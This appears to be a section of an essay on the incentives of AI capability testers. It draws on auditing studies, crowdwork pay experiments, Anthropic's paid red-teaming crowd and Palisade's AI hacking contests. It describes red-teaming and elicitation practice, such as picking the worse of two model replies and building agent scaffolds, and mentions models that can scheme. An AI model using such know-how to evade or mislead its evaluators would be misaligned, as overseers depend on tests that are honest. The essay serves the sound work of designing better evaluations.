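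Leicht also argues that developers can benefit from alarming results, because a report that a model can scheme or plan attacks also advertises how capable it is. So developers may not always hope for a low score. They may prefer one that makes the model look impressive but falls just below the threshold at which they would have to act. When Leicht wrote, soon after OpenAI's o1 came out, he saw no sign that test results affected releases. OpenAI's later delay of Astra suggests that crossing a threshold now has a real downside for developers, so the benefit he describes probably applies mostly to results below the threshold.

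By September 2026, some White House officials and AI executives saw existing evaluators as too closely tied to the top companies, Curi reported. Critics had also singled out people at METR for links to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. Companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at leading developers are well placed to test those developers' models.

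These social ties don't show which way an evaluator will lean. Gyges argues from them that METR will be too gentle with Anthropic, while other critics cite similar ties as a reason to expect alarmism. METR's publications don't fit either accusation neatly. It criticised Anthropic's risk report, but it also judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. An organisation that only wanted to make AI look powerful would not choose to publish that result.

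Developers also have good reason to dispute a false alarm. An incentive to find something alarming should make a tester search harder, as concern for safety did in the worked example. Leicht's concern could therefore explain why testers miss a capability they never looked for, if dull but serious risks attract little money or attention, but not why they would miss one they were looking for. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models introduce security flaws into software. He blamed a focus on performance, not alarmism, but the neglected risk is of the same dull but serious kind.

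Leicht would separate the people who carry out evaluations from those who campaign for them. Commercial firms with no particular mission would do the testing, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire and direct them. This would deal with the political objection, and developers would no longer choose their testers. The firms would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless the law required developers to give them access.

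## What happened when auditors in other industries were paid differently?

Economists have tested a separation like the one Leicht proposes, though on polluting factories instead of AI developers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must have an outside firm audit them every year. In 2009 and 2010, the state's pollution regulator worked with four economists to change who chose and paid the auditors at half the plants in two industrial regions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the results. Because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random, the experiment provides stronger evidence than a comparison of auditors who happened to have different contracts.

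### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Normally, a plant hired its own auditor and agreed on a fee with them. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar a firm for filing a false report.

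The prices suggested that auditors were skipping much of the work. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800.

To check the auditors' reports, the economists sent staff from engineering colleges to take the same measurements in the same places. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

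The experiment covered 473 plants, of which 233 got the new system. The economists assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one. They paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700, which kept the average at $900.

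False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but didn't disappear. Under both systems, auditors reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system, so better auditors joining that system can't explain the improvement.

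About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the normal one. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Part of the difference comes from a few extreme readings at plants under the normal system. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the difference, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

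Only the worst polluters responded, probably because only they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

### Which change deserves the credit

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment shows only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

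Auditors under the new system were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. Their readings then fell gradually until the start of the second year, when accuracy bonuses began and the readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. The jump suggests that the bonuses helped, but this comparison is not randomised, and it assumes that nothing else changed at that time for these plants alone.

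There is also tentative evidence that re-checks mattered. Late in the second year, the colleges began re-checking plants under the normal system too, and auditors who had just had a re-check there became more accurate. The economists could rule out the explanation that auditors did better work simply because they had more money, because a richer firm would have improved its reports under both systems.

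### When the seller of a bond pays for its rating

A credit-rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark for Standard & Poor's rating.

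While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. In a 2011 summary, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and save the borrower $51,000 a year.

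The conflict of interest explains the rise in Standard & Poor's ratings better than the possibility that the agency had been too harsh before 1974. Its ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good grade, and a general correction would have raised other ratings too. However, nobody assigned the payment systems at random, and higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate.

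Charging investors doesn't guarantee accurate ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher returns. Regulations make it costlier for some investors to hold low-rated bonds, so those who want a risky bond's high return also want it to have a good rating. Changing who pays therefore helps only if the new payer wants accurate results. A central fund for AI testing would have the same weakness if the people running it hoped for a quick launch.

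### What predicts how much a factory inspector finds

Clothing and electronics brands pay auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and similar violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

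When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid. They also recorded 4% fewer if someone on the team had inspected the factory before. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time and allowed for the number of earlier audits, so improvement at the factories doesn't fully explain the second result. A returning auditor may look in the same places as last time, or may not want to embarrass people she knows. The data don't show which explanation is right.

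Skill also made a difference. Each extra in-house training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations, or about one more for every seven courses. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference. Experience helped too, but each additional year added less. All-male teams recorded the fewest violations, about 0.35 fewer than all-female teams and nearly 0.5 fewer than mixed teams.

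These are correlations, and nobody re-checked the factories, so a team that records more violations may be more accurate or just stricter. The effect of payment looks small compared with the Gujarat result, but the two studies measure different things. The brands also nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, whereas a Gujarat plant both chose its auditor and paid the fee. Choosing the auditor may well do more damage than paying for the audit.

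*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier summary of the factory findings, recommends that organisations shouldn't pay their own auditors and that auditors should rotate between clients. The case for rotation is weaker, because Gujarat already had its three-year limit when the economists found widespread false reporting, and a new auditor who also depends on the plant's goodwill has much the same reason to be lenient.

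### Do biased auditors know they are biased?

The principal-agent model assumes that testers who cut a search short do so knowingly. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that "intentional corruption is probably the exception" among financial auditors and that unconscious bias is far more common. They call the process moral seduction. An auditor who wants a client's accounts to be sound notices the evidence that they are, examines contrary evidence more harshly, and sincerely believes the resulting conclusion.

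In their example, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts that too, because objecting would cast doubt on his earlier decision. In the third year, he approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix them. By the fourth, he and the client are actively covering up. So the theory allows for deliberate fraud, but as the end of a gradual process that began without any intention to deceive.

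If the theory is right, threats of punishment do little good at the start, because people who think they are being honest don't expect to be punished. Moore and colleagues would instead remove the causes of the bias, including the client's power to dismiss the auditor and the chance of a job with the client later. Their critic Nelson wanted more evidence before anyone reformed the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk.

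Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors in the company group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the investor group, although no real client or money was involved. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have alerted both groups to the risk of bias.

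In a second experiment, people advised either the buyer or the seller of a company, then gave the experimenters a private estimate of its value. They earned a $3 bonus if the estimate came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers still averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The private estimates did not differ significantly between advisers who earned a flat fee and those who earned a share of the client's gains. The advisers realised that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

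Court experts behave similarly. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and misled them about which side had hired them. Their risk scores differed according to the side they thought they were working for. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, after the researchers later sent participants their scores, the participants still tended to think that other kinds of experts were the ones at risk of bias.

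The Gujarat results are hard to explain by wishful thinking, which might lead someone to misread ambiguous accounts but wouldn't put 73% of laboratory readings just under a legal limit. Audits also cost less than the laboratory work, which suggests that auditors made some readings up. Those auditors became much more accurate once the rules rewarded accuracy, whereas a $3 bonus didn't correct the advisers' estimates. That bonus was tiny, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a large one would fail.

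Both accounts can be right about different work. Valuing a company leaves much more room for honest error than taking a chimney reading. Testing an AI model's capabilities is usually closer to valuing a company, because the tester has to judge whether a failure is real or a fault in the setup, whether a better scaffold would help, and when to stop. A tester who depends on the developer could make each of these decisions in the developer's favour and sincerely believe it was right. Nobody ran these experiments on AI evaluators, but accountants and forensic experts also have professional training and codes of ethics, and these don't seem to have protected them from bias.

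### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

Re-checks in Gujarat worked because each plant emitted a definite amount of pollution. Subtracting the college's measurement from the auditor's reported figure gave a fair estimate of the auditor's error, whether the figure was too high or too low.

A capability test has no such figure to check against, because its score is only a lower bound on what the AI system can do. A higher score on a second test can show that the first search was poor, but no second score can confirm that it was good.

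Re-checks could still make testers try harder if the second tester is good. The tester in the earlier example searched for only 44 hours because a finding was worth just $20,000 to her. Suppose a funder sends a random fifth of null results to a second tester, who works independently for 124 hours and has a 92% chance of finding a capability that is there. The second tester would then expose about 18% of the first tester's misses, and a penalty of roughly $440,000 for each exposed miss would get the first tester to search for 124 hours too. A second tester who stopped after 44 hours would expose only 12% of misses, so the penalty would have to be about $680,000. If both testers use the same prompts and have the same blind spots, the second will expose hardly any misses, and no realistic penalty will be enough.

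Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be harder to copy in AI testing, because it paid auditors for matching the re-check. If two AI testers each ran only the default prompt, once, their results would match and both would earn the top rate.

Random assignment and central payment don't have this problem, because they work without anyone knowing the right answer. They stop the developer from choosing a lenient tester or dropping a strict one, which should help whether the resulting bias is deliberate or unconscious. The fee also has to cover the work. A buyer who gets a full report on AISI's short hacking tasks for $1,000, when the computing alone costs about $3,550, should suspect that the tester skipped some runs. A re-check can show whether the runs took place, so it would catch a tester who invented results, but not one who ran everything with a poor scaffold.

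Assigning testers at random is harder when there are few of them. The Gujarat economists had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do the same short, standard job. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, and each has to learn how to get the model to perform at its best. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI testing better than a new evaluator for every model.

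The law also required Gujarat's plants to be audited, and the regulator could close a plant that didn't file an audit report or cut off its water and electricity. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to accept an audit. Even so, about 30% of the Gujarat plants filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but some of those that didn't file under the normal system seem to have been especially dirty.

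## Do better pay and prizes make testers find more?

Experiments on crowdworkers can isolate the effect of pay better than the Gujarat experiment could, because researchers can give hundreds of people the same short task and vary only what they earn. The tasks are trivial compared with testing an AI model. But the experiments offer some evidence on whether higher pay leads people to search more carefully or only to do more of the same work, which anyone who buys tests needs to know.

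Most of them took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for a few cents to a few dollars. Clients can reject bad work, in which case the worker earns nothing and her approval rating falls.

### When money buys quality

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that people paid higher rates did more tasks but didn't do them any better. Their explanation was that workers judge what a task is worth by what it pays, so those on higher rates thought their work was worth more and were no more motivated than anyone else.

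*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports that Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes and saw little difference in quality. Four of the schemes tied pay to performance, and only one of those made a detectable difference. It penalised workers whose answers differed from other workers'. That would be a bad rule for AI testing, because a lone tester who disagrees may have found something the others missed.

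The bonus in that experiment was only 3 cents on top of 30, and Ho and colleagues suspected that it was too small to justify extra effort. They asked people to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 spelling mistakes they had added. Everyone earned a base pay of 50 cents. In the first experiment, with 1,000 workers, a third got no bonus, a third got an extra $1 regardless of performance, and a third got the $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

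People who could earn the conditional bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people with no bonus. Those who got the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. The conditional scheme was cheaper, paying out $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one.

Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar helped because workers were afraid that the client would reject poor work. To test this, they promised some workers their pay for finding a single mistake. Among people with no bonus, those with the promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. In the model that Ho and colleagues propose, a worker chooses the quality *q* that maximises

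*U*(*q*) = *p* · P(base | *q*) + *b* · P(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*).

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is the cost of working to that standard. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about how likely she is to get each payment. If she thinks careless work might lose her the base payment, raising *p* gives her more to lose.

In the earlier worked example, a flat fee gave the tester no reason to search. But if the client can recognise a careless search and refuses to pay for it, even a flat fee gives the tester some motivation.

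Further experiments varied the size of the bonus and the target for earning it. A bonus of 5 cents made little or no difference. Between no bonus and $1, people found more mistakes as the bonus rose, at a rate of 1.4 per dollar, and most of the gain came before the bonus reached $1. The bonus improved the work when people had to find 75% as many mistakes as others had, and probably also when they had to find 25% as many. It didn't when they had to match the others' total, perhaps because some people gave up.

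Workers whose target was 25% of what others found caught 1.9 more mistakes than workers whose target was five, even though the two targets are about equal when there are 20 mistakes to find. Those with the percentage target didn't know the total, so they may have thought they needed more than five. If testers behave the same way, a contract that says exactly how many runs are enough will get about that many.

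### When it buys nothing, or only speed

Performance pay helped again when Ho and colleagues asked people to spot differences between pairs of pictures, but it had no significant effect on two other tasks. In one, 220 people copied out handwriting. Those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. In the other, 400 people transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, but no version of the bonus raised it significantly.

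Time spent on the task explains the pattern fairly well. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, and each extra minute on the pictures with 0.17 more correct answers. For handwriting and transcription, people who took longer did no better. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that performance pay works only on "effort-responsive" tasks, those that people can do better by trying harder. Their evidence is a correlation across four tasks, but the claim fits common sense, since extra pay won't help someone who can't make out the accent in a recording.

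Extra effort probably improves capability elicitation when testers know how to do it. Palisade Research improved its results on InterCode-CTF by patiently reading logs and fixing small faults, which is much like proofreading. For a tester who has never built a scaffold, the work is more like transcribing an accent she can't follow, where trying harder helps little. Ho and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether effort improves the results, by running a small trial on fixed pay and plotting quality against time spent. A buyer of AI tests could run such a trial on an old model whose abilities are well known.

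Paying for the wrong thing can also make work worse. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with paid workers on a difficult real task and found that the payment scheme could make work faster but lower in quality. A fee per test would probably do the same to AI testing, for the reasons Holmström and Milgrom gave.

### Very small payments

Economists disagree about whether a token payment can be worse than none. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), students offered a small payment for each right answer did worse than students offered nothing extra. According to the paper's 1998 draft, all 160 students got 60 shekels for turning up and had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a test like those used for university admission.

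| Extra pay per right answer | Average right answers (out of 50) | Students with fewer than 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

Much of the drop came from students who hardly tried. Without the students who got fewer than 16 right, the averages were 33.1 for no pay and 30.7 for tiny pay, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Tripling the higher rate did not raise the average score.

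A second experiment sent pairs of teenagers from door to door to collect for charity. Pairs who got nothing collected 239 shekels on average, pairs who kept 1% collected 154, and pairs who kept 10% collected 219. Gneezy and Rustichini think that any mention of payment turns a favour into a job, and people then judge whether the job pays enough. Managers don't seem to expect this. When 53 other students could choose whether to pay their partner the 0.1 shekel out of their own winnings, 46 did.

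DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, looked for the same effect in a much larger experiment and didn't find it. They paid 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers a flat $1 to alternately press the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, and split them into 18 groups, each given a different reason to press faster. Each pair of presses scored a point.

| Offer on top of the flat $1 | Average points |
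|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| An unexpected 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| A 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid to the Red Cross | 1,907 |
| 10 cents per 100 points, paid to the Red Cross | 1,918 |
| A 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
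| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

People on the lowest rate could expect to earn only a cent or two extra, but they scored 24% more than people offered no extra pay. The 208 academics who forecast the results underestimated the score at that rate by more than 200 points on average. Above that rate, returns fell quickly. A tenfold rise from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points added only 7%.

The two experiments may have had different results because their tasks differ. A student might enjoy a puzzle or feel proud of doing well at it, and a small payment could spoil that. Pressing two keys for ten minutes offers no such pleasure. Testing an AI model is closer to the puzzle, so I take seriously the risk that a small payment would insult volunteers and academics, who often test models out of curiosity or concern.

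Telling people how others had scored, or that the work mattered, raised scores by 15% to 21% at no cost, though every form of personal payment for points raised them more. A red-team organiser who tells participants that they're helping AI safety probably gets some extra effort from them. However, DellaVigna and Pope measured only speed, and a tester who works faster doesn't necessarily look in better places.

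### Anthropic's paid crowd

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how Anthropic paid people to attack its chatbots, which were far weaker than today's. Anthropic recruited 307 people through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. It paid the Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and the Upwork workers $20 an hour. The Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time.

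Anthropic didn't select testers for expertise and didn't know what expertise they had. It gave them loose instructions to make the assistant say something harmful and asked them to rate their success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. The software offered two replies at every turn and let testers pick the worse one, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad reply without extra work.

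Mechanical Turk workers earned money for finishing conversations, regardless of the quality of their attacks. Someone who finished a set in 15 minutes earned twice as much per hour as someone who took 30. Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks in all, a high volume that Mason and Watts might have predicted.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. They averaged around 620 each, which would be worth roughly $900 to $1,200 at the Mechanical Turk rate, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. These figures include attacks that failed. Anthropic also estimated how good each person was at drawing out harmful replies, and found that some were particularly effective and others weren't.

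Anthropic didn't compare pay levels, so we don't know whether more money would have improved the weaker attackers. The student quiz allows a rough comparison between the effects of pay and talent. A re-analysis by Rydval and Ortmann, quoted in Decision Science News, found that the largest gap in median score between any two pay levels was 13 right answers. Among students who all earned 1 shekel per answer, the same gap separated the 25th and 75th percentiles. Someone hiring red-teamers might therefore do as well by running a short paid trial and keeping the best performers as by raising everyone's pay.

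Anthropic would have had trouble paying a bonus for each successful attack, because people often disagreed about how successful an attack had been. Workers reported success about 35% of the time. Three other people reviewed each of 1,000 conversations, and their agreement with one another and the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was 0.49 when Anthropic reduced the ratings to success or failure. Ho and colleagues could pay people for finding spelling mistakes because they had planted the mistakes themselves. Success is also easy to verify in hacking tests that end in a secret string, but not in most tests of harmful conversation.

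### Contract work in 2025 and 2026

Much paid red-teaming now goes through companies that also hire people to write training data and grade chatbots' answers. For example, contract raters check Google's new models for unsafe replies, according to a Guardian report that Casilli (2025) reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Most of the evidence on working conditions concerns the data work, but often the same people do the red-teaming.

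Pay varies widely. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) describes the top of the market. In November 2025, Business Insider reported on a project that paid $16 an hour at Mercor, one of the largest of these companies. Some of its contractors had previously earned as much as $60. Mercor's chief executive had said that the company paid $95 an hour on average and its rivals about $30. A journalist told Nieman Lab that she was getting a similar rate, $35, from Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI.

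Pay cuts may affect testers' work more than pay levels do. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports an experiment in which the size of a performance bonus on its own affected neither quality nor effort, but both rose or fell with the bonus when it changed between two tasks of the same kind. One Mercor contractor told Business Insider that the company had closed a project and replaced it with a similar one that paid $10 less per hour. A red-teamer whose pay drops from $60 to $50 an hour may try less hard than one who has never earned more than $50.

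The work is also unstable. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was in and out of seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, according to the Longreads (2026) extract from her essay *I Work in Hollywood*, which describes red-team work among other jobs. Mercor told her that it tries to give people as much notice as possible when projects change. Someone who spends a week or two on each project barely learns a model's weaknesses, and has little reason to build a reputation with a client she'll never work for again.

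Time limits make the problem worse. In a survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), more than half of those with an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union survey probably attracts people with complaints, so the true shares may be lower. In the red-teaming exercises that *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed, time limits ranged from 30 minutes, in Anthropic's 2022 study, to two weeks.

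Some contractors have responded by not really doing the work. Internal Scale AI documents, which Inc. magazine obtained and Futurism summarised, describe a programme in which experts were supposed to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded it with gibberish, wrong information and chatbot-written reasoning, and many got paid anyway. In Ho and colleagues' model, when a client pays for gibberish, workers are almost certain to receive the base payment whatever the quality of their work, so they have no reason to do more than the minimum.

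Testers can legitimately use chatbots in red-teaming, where automated attacks are a normal method. Chatbot use becomes a problem when a developer pays for human ingenuity and gets the output of a tool it could have run itself. The developer then believes that human and automated searches have both failed, when both searches were automated.

Clients may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a messaging group whose organiser offered "verified Outlier accounts" supposedly based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Anyone who buys such an account avoids the skill and identity checks, because somebody else has already passed them. Platforms try to monitor their workers. Scale AI contractors told Eastern Eye that software tracked their activity and took screenshots, and a source told the outlet that the purpose was accurate payment. Such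 software can show that somebody was typing for an hour, but not whether she was following up a promising failure or repeating an attack that never works.

Red-teamers also have to read and write disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that short contracts, poor health cover and non-disclosure agreements make it hard for them to do this safely for long. It suggests that steadier employment could make red-teaming more effective as well as healthier. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but it seems likely, since the people who get good at red-teaming would stay.

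### Palisade's contests

An elicitation bounty avoids some of these problems by paying for the score rather than the hours worked. Palisade tried this twice in March 2025, as Petrov and Volkov describe.

The first contest ran for 48 hours on the platform of Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions. It had 20 challenges in codebreaking and in working out what an unfamiliar program does, which AI agents had to solve without human help. Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes. It chose the challenges expecting AI to solve about half of them, based on how its own older agent had done on similar ones.

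Seven agents took part, two of them Palisade's own. Four solved 19 of the 20 challenges, one solved 18 and the other two solved 14. Altogether 403 teams registered, nearly all of them human, and the best agent came 20th.

Petrov and Volkov take this as evidence of the power of crowdsourcing, but their results give only mixed support. They had used an older Palisade agent to set the difficulty, and it should have solved about ten challenges. It was one of the agents that solved 14, so the challenges were easier than intended, and part of the surprise came from that rather than from the crowd. One of the four agents that solved 19 was Palisade's other entry, the off-the-shelf coding agent mentioned earlier, so Palisade would have learned that AI could solve 19 challenges even if no outside team had entered.

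The best-placed team, CAI, spent about 500 hours building its agent. Another team, Imperturbable, spent 17, mostly adjusting prompts to stop the model from guessing and make it inspect each task before choosing a plan. The two tied on challenges solved, and CAI ranked 13 places higher only because it was faster. Several entrants solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so extra effort could hardly raise a score, much as in Ho and colleagues' handwriting task. The tie therefore doesn't show that CAI's other 483 hours were wasted.

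The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was larger and took place a few days later. This annual Hack The Box event had 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. CAI's agent solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with an outside machine, which Palisade's software wasn't built to do.

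This is better evidence for opening the work to outsiders. If Palisade had relied only on its own agents, it would have reported that AI could solve five of the 62 challenges, when it could solve at least 20. The difference came from a gap in Palisade's preparation that a second team, with different habits, happened not to share. The result rests on a single outside team, though, because only CAI came back for the second contest.

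Public contests also provide a large human comparison group, which private tests usually lack. Petrov and Volkov used times recorded by Hack The Box to estimate that AI agents in early 2025 could solve half of the challenges that took the median participant about an hour.

### Who turns up

Palisade had expected companies that sell AI hacking tools to welcome the publicity. It invited nine, but most didn't reply and none accepted. It also invited three research groups and two leading AI developers, and got one team from each. The other outside teams, including CAI, volunteered without an invitation.

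Petrov and Volkov guess that the companies already had customers and didn't need to prove themselves in public, or could point to their rankings in established bug bounty programmes. The prize money can't have been much of an attraction either. If CAI had won the full $7,500, it would have earned $15 an hour for its 500 hours, less than the lowest-paid Mercor project. CAI presumably built its agent for other reasons and entered the agent because it was ready.

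A contest is therefore a cheap way to find out what people can already do, but a much weaker way to get new work done. This makes a null result hard to interpret. It might mean that the model can't do the task, or that the people who could have shown otherwise didn't enter.

Some of them may be able to earn more elsewhere. Chris Canal estimates that one unpublished software flaw is worth $50,000 to $100,000, many times Palisade's prize pool. Palisade's challenges were exercises with no flaws worth selling, but a scaffold good enough to win would probably also be good at finding flaws in real software. A company that owns such a scaffold may prefer to use it for that and keep its workings secret.

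Petrov and Volkov describe how two of the five outside teams built their agents. A score without a method still raises the lower bound on what the model can do, but a developer can't use it to test the next model properly. An organiser can require entrants to share their method to win the prize, but this could put off the strongest entrants.

### Paying only the winner

Companies have used bug bounties for years to find flaws in ordinary software, but people chasing the same reward often report the same bug. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan et al., 2021) cites research in which 30% to 40% of reports were duplicates. Only the first report of a bug earns anything, even if somebody else has spent weeks on it, so researchers move quickly to new programmes with higher payouts and easier bugs. HackerOne, a large bounty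 platform, had paid out more than $62 million by then, or about $138 for each of its 450,000 registered hackers.

The earlier worked example shows how competition can spread effort thinly. Suppose *n* equally good testers start at the same time, and a prize *V* goes to the first to find the capability. An extra hour is now worth something to a tester only if none of her rivals has already found it. Each of them does best to stop after

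*h* = (1/*n*λ) ln(πλ*V*/*c*)

hours, which is the old answer divided by *n*. With a prize of $100,000 and the other numbers unchanged, one tester would search for 124 hours, two would search for 62 hours each, and ten would search for about 12 hours each. The total is 124 hours every time, and the chance that somebody finds the capability stays at 92%. The answer does arrive sooner. But a capability that takes more than a day to reveal, as Astra's attack on a browser did, would be out of reach for all ten.

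The model leaves out the best argument for a crowd: ten people may search in ten different ways. It also assumes that people care only about the expected payout. Participants in DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment worked less hard for a 1% chance of $1 than for a guaranteed cent, although the two are worth the same on average. A tester who needs money for rent has even more reason to prefer a job with guaranteed pay.

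Organisers can reduce the waste by letting people cooperate. Cuevas and colleagues interviewed the top five teams in a 2019 hacking competition on picoCTF, the student platform that later supplied InterCode's challenges. Several had members who had never met. They divided the work by speciality, which kept them from solving the same problem twice. Only US school students could win money, but more than 46,000 teams registered, so prizes did not draw most of them.

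Another way is to share the risk. In late 2024 AISI offered a bounty for new tests of how well AI models act on their own, and for scaffolds that would improve its results. Applicants first sent in only a design. If AISI approved a test design, the applicant got feedback and £2,000 for computing costs while building the test. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and promised to tell people as early as possible how likely they were to be paid. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds, so teams could be paid for handing over their methods.

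At those rates, CAI's 500 hours would have cost £50,000 to £100,000, many times what Palisade spent. Imperturbable's 17 hours would have cost £1,700 to £3,400. The builders still carried some risk, because AISI made the full payment only if the finished work met its criteria. But the payment didn't depend on whether any model turned out to be dangerous.

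## What if the tester lacks the skill?

Higher pay won't produce a good test if the testers don't know how to run one. A tester has to know the dangerous field well enough to set a realistic task and judge the answers, and also how to get good work out of a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, anyone reviewing the design of such a test needs deep expertise in both. Many people have only one of the two, including many biologists who have never built a scaffold for a model and many scaffold builders who have never grown cells.

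### How each gap lowers a score

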